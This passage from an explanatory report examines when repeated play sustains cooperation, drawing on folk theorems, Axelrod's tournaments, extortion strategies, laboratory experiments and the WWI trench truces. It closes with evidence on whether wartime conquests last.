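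The outcomes differ because the grim-trigger formula gives a different threshold in each case. In the first case the threshold is 0.6, and δ eventually falls below it. Cooperation is impossible from then on, so backward induction rules it out in the earlier rounds too. In the second case the threshold is 0.5, and δ never falls that low.

The players need not live forever. Benoît and Krishna also derive a folk theorem for overlapping generations, in which each player has a limited life but new players keep replacing old ones. States and companies fit this description better than individuals do.

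In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, a little doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that Column sees a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Column's last move. A Row without this restriction has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because the first time it defects against a cooperating Column, it reveals that it is unrestricted, and both players then defect until the end. Column has a reason to cooperate while many rounds remain, because each of its defections provokes one from Row.

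Kreps and colleagues calculated a limit on how early defection can start. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the limit is 63 rounds before the end. With a 1% chance, it is 603. The limit does not depend on the length of the game, so in a thousand-round game with a 10% chance, the players cooperate in at least the first 937 rounds. This result excludes any equilibrium that could be replaced by another that is better for one player and no worse for the other. The true limits are probably closer to the end, since Kreps and colleagues describe theirs as loose. Andreoni and Miller later tested this explanation in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

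Doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of when the game ends makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that all players know something, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Backward induction needs this entire chain, which makes it fragile.

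But doubt does not always lead to cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each see a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation for its own sake. They may cooperate until near the end or defect throughout, depending on what each expects. If only one of them has such a doubt, both defect in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the right kind of doubt can bring back equilibria with almost any payoffs above the minmax level in a long finite game, including unequal ones.

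### Seeing what the other player did

A defector gains more the longer it takes the other player to notice. If Column needs k rounds to detect Row's defection, Row collects 5 points in each of those rounds, and the condition for cooperation changes from δ ≥ 0.5 to δᵏ ≥ 0.5. This means δ has to be at least 0.87 with a five-round delay and 0.93 with a ten-round delay.

In larger groups, the delay depends on how news of a defection spreads. Conitzer's slides describe a model in which agents learn of a defection only as the news reaches them through a social network. In experiments on random networks, the outcome shifted sharply between complete cooperation and complete defection as the benefit of cooperation and the discount factor changed.

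Errors can end cooperation even when neither player has defected. Suppose that in each round Row and Column have a 10% chance of both seeing a defection that didn't happen. If they use grim trigger, the first false alarm ends their cooperation forever. With δ at 0.9, the relationship is then worth about 20.5 points to each of them, compared with 30 if there were no errors. More forgiving strategies lose less to false alarms, but they also punish real defectors less.

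*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the folk theorem still holds when players see only a noisy result of each other's actions. The main condition is that, for any two players, the results must make it possible to distinguish a deviation by one from a deviation by the other. For example, a project run by two business partners may fail through bad luck or because one of them did too little work. If failure is equally likely whichever partner was lazy, they can't tell from it whom to punish. But if laziness by one tends to cause late deliveries and laziness by the other tends to cause accounting errors, they can work out over time who is responsible.

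These conditions also assume that everybody sees the same results. Two rivals who each rely on their own intelligence services may not agree that a defection happened.

### Partners who can leave

Grim trigger also fails if a defector can find a new partner who knows nothing about its past. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) consider a large population whose members play in pairs, can leave at any time and cannot check a new partner's history. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who betrays one partner after another gets 5 points per round, while players in loyal pairs get 3 each. Berker and Conitzer give employment and research collaborations as examples, and suggest that AI agents such as trading bots might hide their identities more easily than people can.

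Their remedy, which they call hazing, is to start every relationship with low payoffs. Everyone defects for the first two rounds with a new partner, cooperates afterwards, and abandons any partner who departs from this plan. A serial defector then gets 1, 1 and 5 points with each partner, an average of 2.33 per round. One round of hazing would not be enough. The defector would get 1 and 5, which average 3, the same as steady cooperation, and discounting would favor defection because the 2-point gain comes a round before the 2-point loss. The two-round plan is stable when δ is at least 0.62. Hazing also lowers honest players' payoffs, so with δ at 0.9, a new relationship is worth 26.2 points instead of 30.

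Partners can reduce this loss by building up cooperation gradually. In Berker and Conitzer's main example, each player gets 4 points from mutual defection, 5 from limited cooperation and 8 from full cooperation, while a player who betrays a fully cooperative partner gets 14. Players must lose more from hazing than the 6 extra points they would gain from a betrayal. Compared with full cooperation, they lose 4 + 3 = 7 points from one round of defection and one of limited cooperation, but 8 from two rounds of defection.

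One player may have to bear more of the burden than the other. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which the stable plan that loses the fewest points starts with a round that gives one player 5 points and the other 50, before both get 99 in every later round. Freedom to leave can also prevent partners with opposed preferences from taking turns. If Row gets its preferred outcome in the first round and Column is due to get its own in the second, Row can leave after the first round and start again with somebody else.

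Anonymity has also undermined cooperation in practice. Fleischmann and colleagues cite research on Gnutella, a file-sharing network that declined as more of its users downloaded files without sharing any.

### Cooperation is one equilibrium among many

Even when every condition holds, the folk theorem does not make cooperation the only equilibrium. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient Row and Column are. Rasmusen (1992) summarised the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and Benoît and Krishna describe the set of outcomes as "essentially unrestricted."

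Some of these equilibria are very unequal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, the first player averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points a round and the second averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. The first player accepts this because it would otherwise get 1 point a round. If a shared signal decides when the second player may defect, the arrangement holds when the exploited player's δ is at least 0.65 and the exploiter's is at least 0.43. The exploited player needs more patience because it has less to lose if the arrangement ends.

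The second player could defect much more often. If it cooperates in just over a third of the rounds, the first player still averages more than 1 point, and sufficiently patient players can sustain the arrangement. The second player then averages about 4.3 points. Repetition may therefore give a weaker party little protection, because the theorem guarantees that party only slightly more than its minmax payoff.

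Players can also cooperate in ways that look like conflict, such as when Row and Column take turns being the lone defector. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 5 in the next round. Defecting instead would bring 1 point in every round from then on. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.25, so players who are too impatient for steady mutual cooperation may still be able to take turns.

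Premise 3, that repeated play makes cooperation worthwhile, is therefore too strong. Repeated play can make cooperation a best reply, but only to a player who rewards it. The same proof that equal cooperation can be an equilibrium also shows that one player exploiting the other can be an equilibrium.

### Incompatible demands

Two players who both want to cooperate may still fail if they aim at different equilibria. Suppose δ is 0.9 and Row uses grim trigger, expecting Column to cooperate every round. Column also expects Row to cooperate every round, but plans to repeat a cycle of seven rounds of cooperation and three of defection, and to defect forever if Row ever defects. Both cooperate for seven rounds. Column then defects in the eighth as planned, Row treats this as a betrayal, and both defect in every round from the ninth on.

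| | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|
| Column accepts Row's terms | 30 | 30 |
| Row accepts Column's terms | 24 | 34 |
| Neither gives way | 20 | 22 |

Each player would have done better by accepting the other's terms than by sticking to its own. But each does best if the other gives way, so the choice between the two plans resembles the game of Chicken. If Row could convince Column early that it would never accept less than equal treatment, Column would do better to comply. Column has the same reason to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other wants, neither can adapt and they end up in the bottom row.

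More patience doesn't solve this problem, because it adds equilibria without helping the players choose one. A shared idea of fairness would help, and a player who asks for equal treatment probably has a better chance of finding partners who agree. In a symmetric game like this one, mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome. When one player is much stronger, the players may disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or shares in proportion to strength.

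*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proposes another way for AI agents to narrow the choice among equilibria. Each agent sees a number that measures how similar its policy is to the other's, so it can choose to cooperate only with agents similar enough to itself. Under certain conditions on this measure, the best equilibrium of a game like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and gives both agents the same payoff. But agents who benefit from an unequal arrangement have little reason to adopt such a system.

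### When cautious players choose cooperation

Risk dominance is one way to predict which equilibrium players will choose. As in the stag hunt, we ask what a player should do if it thinks its opponent is equally likely to play either of two strategies, in this case grim trigger and constant defection. Row's totals are as follows.

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
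| Row plays grim trigger | 3 / (1 − δ) | δ / (1 − δ) |
| Row always defects | 5 + δ / (1 − δ) | 1 / (1 − δ) |

Adding up each row and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 + δ for grim trigger and 6 − 4δ for constant defection. Grim trigger does at least as well when 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, that is, when δ is at least 0.6. In general, the threshold is

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P) / (T − S).

When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who is unsure of its partner does better by defecting. When δ is much higher, cooperation needs very little trust. At δ = 0.9, a player who plays grim trigger against a constant defector loses only 1 point, while one who defects against grim trigger misses out on 16. Row should therefore try cooperation if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that Column is playing grim trigger. This is a much better argument for cooperation than the folk theorem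 alone, although it leaves out all other strategies, including the unequal ones.

Unlike the grim-trigger condition, the risk-dominance threshold depends on S, the payoff of a player who cooperates alone. If a lone cooperator in Axelrod's game lost 10 points instead of getting 0, the threshold for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium would stay at 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.87. If it lost 95 points, the risk-dominance threshold would be 0.98. A player that one betrayal could cripple may therefore have good reason to defect first, even if both sides know they would gain from lasting cooperation.

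## What tournaments and experiments with people show

Repeated games can have many equilibria, and game theory does not settle which one players will reach. Researchers have tried to find out by having computer programs and people play these games. The best-known attempts are two tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980.

### Axelrod's tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod asked scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to write programs to play it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the rules. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the examples above, and the program with the most total points won. In a match, two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200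 each.

Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match. Axelrod published an analysis of the results and invited new entries. He received 62, and tit-for-tat won again. In this second tournament, the entrants no longer knew how long a match would last. According to Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, the rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.997. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

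Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, punishes defection at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, and is easy to understand. He called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places in the first tournament.

Matches against an entry called Downing show the value of forgiveness. Downing defected in the first two rounds against tit-for-tat and then tried cooperating. Tit-for-tat punished both defections and then resumed cooperating, so each program scored 597 points. An entry that played grim trigger defected in every round after Downing's first defection and scored 207 points against it.

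Tit-for-tat defects only after the other program has defected, so it can't outscore that program and would be no use to a player who cares only about being ahead. In the first tournament, it would have come last if programs had been ranked by matches won. It came first because it and its partners both reached high scores.

### The effect of the other entries

Tit-for-tat's success also depended on which other programs took part. Axelrod called Downing and one other low-ranking entry "kingmakers" because they largely determined the order of the nice programs.

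Rapoport and colleagues tested how much the format of Axelrod's first tournament affected the result. They divided its 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and calculated the winner for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and another entry won 25%. Both had scored 600 points to tit-for-tat's 595 in their matches with it, which is exactly what a program gets by cooperating until the last two of 200 rounds and then defecting. Nice programs won 99.7% of the time, so Axelrod's advice not to defect first (or not until the very end) was much better supported than his case for tit-for-tat.

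Knight and colleagues recovered the original code for the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Most of the others went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which usually plays like tit-for-tat but is designed to break out of long feuds. The programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat, so the field favored tit-for-tat.

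Tit-for-tat does less well against newer strategies. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from later research to the original entries, Borufsen's program did best among the originals, in 16th place. Most of the top places went to strategies trained by machine learning, which cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an earlier tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never won.

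Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum gave a more general reason for caution in 1987, when they proved that no pure strategy (one that does not randomise) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if future rounds matter enough. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, no small group using other strategies can spread.

For example, suppose that nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat and δ is 0.9. A few newcomers play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, and a few play tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat gets 23.7 points from the match. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection, cooperates from then on and gets 27. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats do equally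 well in all other matches, so tit-for-two-tats spreads. But a player who defects in every second round can exploit a population that plays tit-for-two-tats.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

In Axelrod's tournaments, programs never made a move by accident. Real players make mistakes, and tit-for-tat does poorly when they do. Suppose Row and Column both play tit-for-tat and Row defects once by accident. In the next round, Column defects while Row cooperates. Then Row defects while Column cooperates, and they keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points each per round. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. In a long game with rare mistakes, the average falls to 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose every move by tossing a coin.

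*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists two later champions, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Both recover from mistakes better than tit-for-tat does.

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates right after the other player defects. If it does so one time in three, a feud ends after about three rounds on average. It cannot safely forgive more often than this. With Axelrod's payoffs, a single defection gains 2 points. The defector then returns to cooperation and has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points in the next round, when its partner may retaliate. The expected loss is also 2 points, so if the partner forgave more often, even a very patient player would profit from an occasional defection.

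Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and changes it otherwise. If Row defects by accident, it gets 5 points and defects again, while Column gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point and switch back to cooperation, so the feud lasts two rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift also takes advantage of players who never retaliate, because it keeps defecting after an accidental defection. But it does poorly against constant defectors, since it cooperates every second round. Its punishment is also mild, because with Axelrod's payoffs a deliberate defector gains 2 points and loses 2 in the next round. Any discounting therefore makes defection worthwhile.

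Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would come out wrong. Average cooperation dropped from 75% to 65%, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues call this comparison a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

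### Extortion

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that some simple strategies can force an unfair division on the other player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers had long assumed that none could. In one of the paper's examples, Row looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the following probabilities.

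| What happened in the last round | Chance that Row cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Row cooperated, Column defected | 1/2 |
| Row defected, Column cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these numbers, Row's long-run average exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as Column's does, whatever Column does. If Column always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. The more Column cooperates, the more both get, so Column does best by cooperating every time. Row then cooperates in about 64% of rounds and averages 3.73 points, while Column averages 1.91.

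Column can resist only by defecting, which lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare its position to that of the second player in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal makes sense if Row might lower its demands in response, but it achieves nothing if Row has fixed its strategy.

People give in to extortion in some conditions. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

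Extortion becomes less successful once it is common, however, because two extortioners hold each other to the payoff for mutual defection. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. With their settings, extortion did well only in populations of about ten players or fewer, where lowering others' payoffs is nearly as useful as raising one's own. In larger populations, extortioners helped displace constant defectors and then lost out to win-stay, lose-shift.

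The outcome changes if the two sides belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that the population that adapts more slowly can come to extort the other. The faster side keeps adapting to its opponents, and its best response to an extortioner is to cooperate. In one simulation, the slower side ended up with more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. Repeated play between two separate groups may therefore favour the one less willing or able to change.

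### People in the laboratory

Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, objected that thirty years of simulations like these had produced almost no successful applications to real cases. Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence about people. The largest review is Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, which pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

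In these experiments, pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for money. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew, and this probability served as δ. When a game ended, each participant started another, usually with a new partner. The experiments covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, including some games with only one round.

Dal Bó and Fréchette checked whether people cooperated more often when δ was above the two thresholds from the previous section. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game.

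| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

People cooperated more above each threshold, and the difference grew with experience, mostly because they learned to defect when cooperation was not profitable. Early studies had found only a weak effect of repetition, probably because their participants played only one repeated game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, but from 20% to 81% among people in their fifteenth game.

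But even when cooperation was an equilibrium, only about half of the experienced players tried it. When it was an equilibrium without being risk-dominant, they cooperated about as rarely as in games with a single round. Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. Two of the experiments had a δ of 0.875, and cooperation was risk-dominant in both, but by the seventh game 86% of people cooperated in the first and only about a third in the second. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 3 points and mutual defection 1, a lone cooperator got about 0.3 points in the first experiment and −6 in the second.

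A better predictor of cooperation was how confident a player needed to be that its partner would play grim trigger rather than always defect. (This was 6% in the earlier example with δ at 0.9.) People cooperated more in games that required less confidence, and cooperation rates were high only in games that required very little.

Luck also affected whether people cooperated. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually faced somebody new. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five. Two groups playing the same game may therefore develop quite different habits.

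Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that three strategies, constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, together accounted for most of the behaviour in 15 of the 17 cases they examined. Almost nobody used win-stay, lose-shift, despite its success in simulations.

These results partly support premise 3, since repetition does make people cooperate more, and roughly for the reasons the theory gives.

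### Unequal players

The two players in each of these experiments faced the same payoffs. *Social dilemmas among unequals*, a 2019 article by Oliver Hauser, Christian Hilbe and colleagues, studied players who could contribute to a common project but differed in how much they had to give (their endowment) and how much good each contribution did (their productivity).

A small example shows how inequality matters. In every round, Row and Column each decide whether to contribute their whole endowment. Row's contribution grows by a factor of 1.9 and Column's by a factor of 1.3, and the two split the result equally. Row gets back 0.95 of each point it contributes, so it loses 0.05, while Column loses 0.35. If both play grim trigger, a player who stops contributing avoids this loss but gives up its half of the other's multiplied contribution from the next round on. Both keep contributing if, for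 each player, δ times that half is at least the player's loss from contributing its whole endowment.

| Row's endowment | Column's endowment | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 30 | none |
| 140 | 10 | none |

Some inequality helps here if the more productive player has more to give, because Column then has more to lose. It makes cooperation harder if the less productive player has more to give. When the gap is extreme, cooperation fails whichever player is richer, because the poorer player's contributions are worth less to the richer player than what the richer player gives up by continuing.

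Hauser and colleagues reached the same general conclusions in their model and then tested them on people. Total earnings were highest when the more productive participants had the larger endowments, and cooperation soon broke down when the less productive ones did. Repeated meetings therefore make a rich party cooperate with a poor one only if the poor party has something to offer or withhold that the rich one would miss.

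### Truces in the trenches

Laboratory participants have little reason to dislike each other, and they can't do each other much harm. Enemy soldiers in the First World War could kill each other, but for long periods on the Western Front, soldiers on both sides avoided doing so. One British staff officer was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while his own side took no notice.

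Axelrod devoted a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* to these truces, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of diaries, letters and memoirs from the trenches. He treated the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between small units, typically battalions of about a thousand men. On any given day, a unit gained by weakening the enemy, since a major battle might follow. But both units preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. In most wars small units meet and move on, but here the same units faced each other for weeks, so each could punish the other for breaking the peace.

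Many details fit this reading. Troops left the enemy's ration carts alone because the enemy could easily shell theirs. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British what they could do if provoked. Retaliation was often two or three times as heavy as the offence. When a battalion moved out, it explained the local understandings to its replacement, so cooperation survived the change. In some places the artillery fired at the same target at the same time every evening, which looked aggressive to headquarters but harmed nobody.

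The soldiers' feelings changed as well. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a German climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod concluded that cooperation had led the two sides to care about each other's welfare, which made further cooperation more valuable to both.

The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees, arguing in *Methodology as ideology* that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. If he is right, a soldier who didn't shoot was doing what was best for himself that day, and repetition isn't needed to explain it. In a post on Good Authority, Gelman notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in her 1986 review of Axelrod's book. A reader of his blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism* (2010) objected that he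 had ignored the long time the soldiers spent facing each other. But that matters only if shooting would have benefited a soldier in a single encounter, which Gelman denies.

Axelrod says that shooting was prudent whatever the other side did, but his evidence for this is thinner than his evidence for retaliation. The ration carts are probably his best case. An officer could have shelled them at little immediate risk, but said he held back because of the enemy's likely response. The truces are therefore good evidence that enemies with no enforceable agreement can restrain each other through the threat of retaliation, but weaker evidence that this threat overcame a strong temptation to attack.

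The generals on both sides wanted the truces to end. The Allied commanders pursued attrition, in which equal losses counted as a gain because Germany would run out of men first. Axelrod says this made the war close to zero-sum for the commanders, but not for the men in the trenches. Headquarters could court-martial soldiers who openly made friends with the enemy, but it could not tell whether a man was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol.

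Raids solved this problem for the commanders. They ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to kill or capture soldiers in the enemy's trenches. The men could not fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. The side that was raided did not know whether more raids would follow, and the attackers had to expect revenge at any time. Units no longer controlled how heavily they retaliated, and soldiers who had lost comrades came to see revenge as a duty. According to Axelrod, the British command had introduced raids mainly to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and did not realise that the raids were ending the truces.

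## Whether winners keep what they win

Premise 2 of the argument is that no winner keeps its gains, because it eventually loses. This assumes both that an agent that keeps fighting is certain to lose at some point and that the loss will undo its earlier gains. We can check the first claim with simple arithmetic, but the second requires evidence of what happened after real wars.

### The arithmetic of eventual loss

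The calculations here are this report's own, and the probabilities are illustrations rather than estimates from history.

Suppose an agent wins each war with probability 0.9, regardless of how earlier wars ended. By the seventh war, it is more likely than not to have lost at least once, and its chance of winning all of the first ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of winning every war shrinks towards zero as the number of wars grows, so an agent that never stops fighting is certain to lose a war eventually.

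This result depends on the risk staying the same. A winner often takes land, weapons or people from the loser, which may make it safer in the next war. If its risk of losing starts at 0.1 and halves after each victory, its chance of never losing is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 0.81, even if the wars go on forever, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few.

The risk could also fall more slowly, to 0.1/n in the nth war. Eventual loss is then certain again, but it takes about 530 wars for a loss to become more likely than not, or 5,300 years at one war every ten years. The table gives the chance that the agent has won every war so far.

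| Wars fought | Risk stays at 0.1 | Risk falls as 0.1/n | Risk halves after each victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 530 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| No end | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

If wars are independent and no single defeat is certain, an agent is certain to lose eventually if and only if its risks of losing each war, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, have an infinite sum. The chance of winning every war is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, and because 1 − r is never greater than e⁻ʳ, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. An infinite sum therefore makes the chance zero. If the sum is finite, then after some war the remaining risks add up to less than one half, and an agent undefeated up to that point has a better than even chance of never losing.

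The halving risks add up to only 0.2. The sum of the 0.1/n risks grows without limit, but it takes more than 12,000 wars to pass 1.

This rule holds only if the wars are independent. Suppose A is equally likely to be invincible or merely strong, and that a merely strong A loses each war with probability 0.2. Before any fighting, A's risk of losing any given war is 0.1. Over an endless series of wars, those risks add up to infinity, yet A has a 0.5 chance of never losing. If A wins its first ten wars, the chance that it is invincible rises to 0.9. A long record of victories is therefore some evidence that the winner will not eventually lose.

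An agent may also never lose if the wars stop. If each victory has a 50% chance of leaving nobody able to fight the winner, an agent that wins each war with 90% probability has an 82% chance of never losing.

Premise 2 therefore requires that the risk of losing doesn't fall too quickly and that opponents don't run out, not just that nobody wins forever.

### Whether conquest pays

Angell (1909) argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest brings an industrial nation no real gain, which would leave the winner with nothing to keep. He reasoned that modern wealth depends on credit and commercial contracts that cross borders. In his view, a conqueror that confiscates property destroys the credit that gave it value and harms its own economy too, while one that respects property leaves the wealth with its owners. Many people dismissed the book's ideas after the First World War began five years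 later, but Angell's claim that war was futile did not imply that nobody would start one.

If Angell was right, a side that would win a war has a reason to avoid it even against an opponent it will never meet again. His claim would support peace without relying on premise 2.

Liberman (1996) came to the opposite conclusion in *Does Conquest Pay?*, which examined five occupations of industrial societies: the German occupations in western Europe in each world war, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could repress resistance and force the defeated population to work for them. Modern economies even helped the occupier, because most people don't grow their own food and must work to eat. Where conquest brought little, as in Belgium during the First World War, he blamed the occupier's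 lack of ruthlessness.

Liberman counted only the economic profits of holding territory. He left out the costs of the war and of retaliation by other states, which a state has to include when deciding whether to attack. He accepted that conquest usually does not pay once those costs are included.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, agreed that scholars had been too quick to assume that nationalist resistance makes every occupation unprofitable. But he objected that Liberman's sample includes only occupations in which the invader had won and controlled enough territory to start extracting wealth. Countries whose people resist hard, such as Vietnam between 1946 and 1975 or Afghanistan in the 1980s, are less likely to be included. France fell quickly in 1940, and the weaknesses that made it easy to conquer may also have made it easy to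 exploit. Nobody knows how much Germany could have extracted from Britain, which it did not conquer.

Brooks also disputed the Soviet case, the only one from after the Second World War. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany in the early years, but later it paid to keep its allies. A RAND study estimated the cost of the whole Soviet empire at as much as 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that put the subsidy to these allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

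Brooks expected conquest to become less profitable in the most advanced economies even if nobody there resisted. An invader can ship grain and machines home, but a modern firm's machines may be of little use without the workers who can run them. Some of the most skilled people will leave if they can. Investors will also be reluctant to fund risky new products under an occupier that can confiscate the proceeds, and the losses from this build up over the years. These are arguments from economic theory, and Brooks did not claim that any of them was decisive alone. They also apply only to wealth that depends on skilled people, so they matter much less to an invader who wants oil, farmland or a harbour.

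Liberman and Brooks asked how much an occupation yields while it lasts. All five occupations Liberman studied ended, two after about four years and the Soviet one after more than forty. That looks like good evidence for premise 2, but in none of these cases did the conquered people win their freedom in a second round between them and the conqueror alone. Germany and Japan lost their conquests because other great powers defeated them, and the Soviet Union let its empire go without losing a war.

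Studies of occupation are also likely to miss the most lasting conquests, because few people today would call them occupations. For example, Prussia annexed the Kingdom of Hanover in 1866, and Hanover is still part of Germany.

### How quickly the defeated recover

The best-known evidence that defeat is temporary comes from A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler's *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977). They projected the pre-war economic growth of countries involved in the two world wars and compared the projections with what happened. Winners and neutral countries stayed fairly close to their projected paths. Losers fell far below theirs but caught up within about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

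A country that ends a war 30% below its projected output must grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than its old trend to catch up in 18 years.

Later studies give partial support. Vally Koubi's *War and Economic Performance* (2005) examined a larger set of countries between 1960 and 1989 and found that growth tended to be faster after longer, bloodier wars. Donald Davis and David Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) found that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War had regained their relative size within about 15 years. But Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008) found that countries typically recover only part of the output they lose in a civil war.

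The phoenix factor is weaker support for premise 2 than it first seems. Organski and Kugler studied a small number of countries in two unusual wars, and their method works only for losers that survived. West Germany and Japan also recovered as allies of the United States, which had defeated them and could have chosen to keep them poor. And a loser can regain its wealth without regaining what the winner took. West Germany was one of the world's richest countries by the 1970s, but the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers stayed with Poland and the Soviet Union.

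### How often war returns

A recovered loser threatens the winner only if it fights again. Researchers have therefore counted how often conflicts recur after different kinds of ending.

*Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008) examines how long peace lasted after 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. In each dispute, a state threatened, displayed or used force, but most disputes fell well short of war. The paper separates a dispute's outcome, such as victory or stalemate, from its settlement, which could be imposed by one side, negotiated by both, or absent. Peace lasted longest after imposed settlements, and the outcome made no significant difference once the settlement was taken into account. Winning apparently did not secure peace unless the winner also imposed terms.

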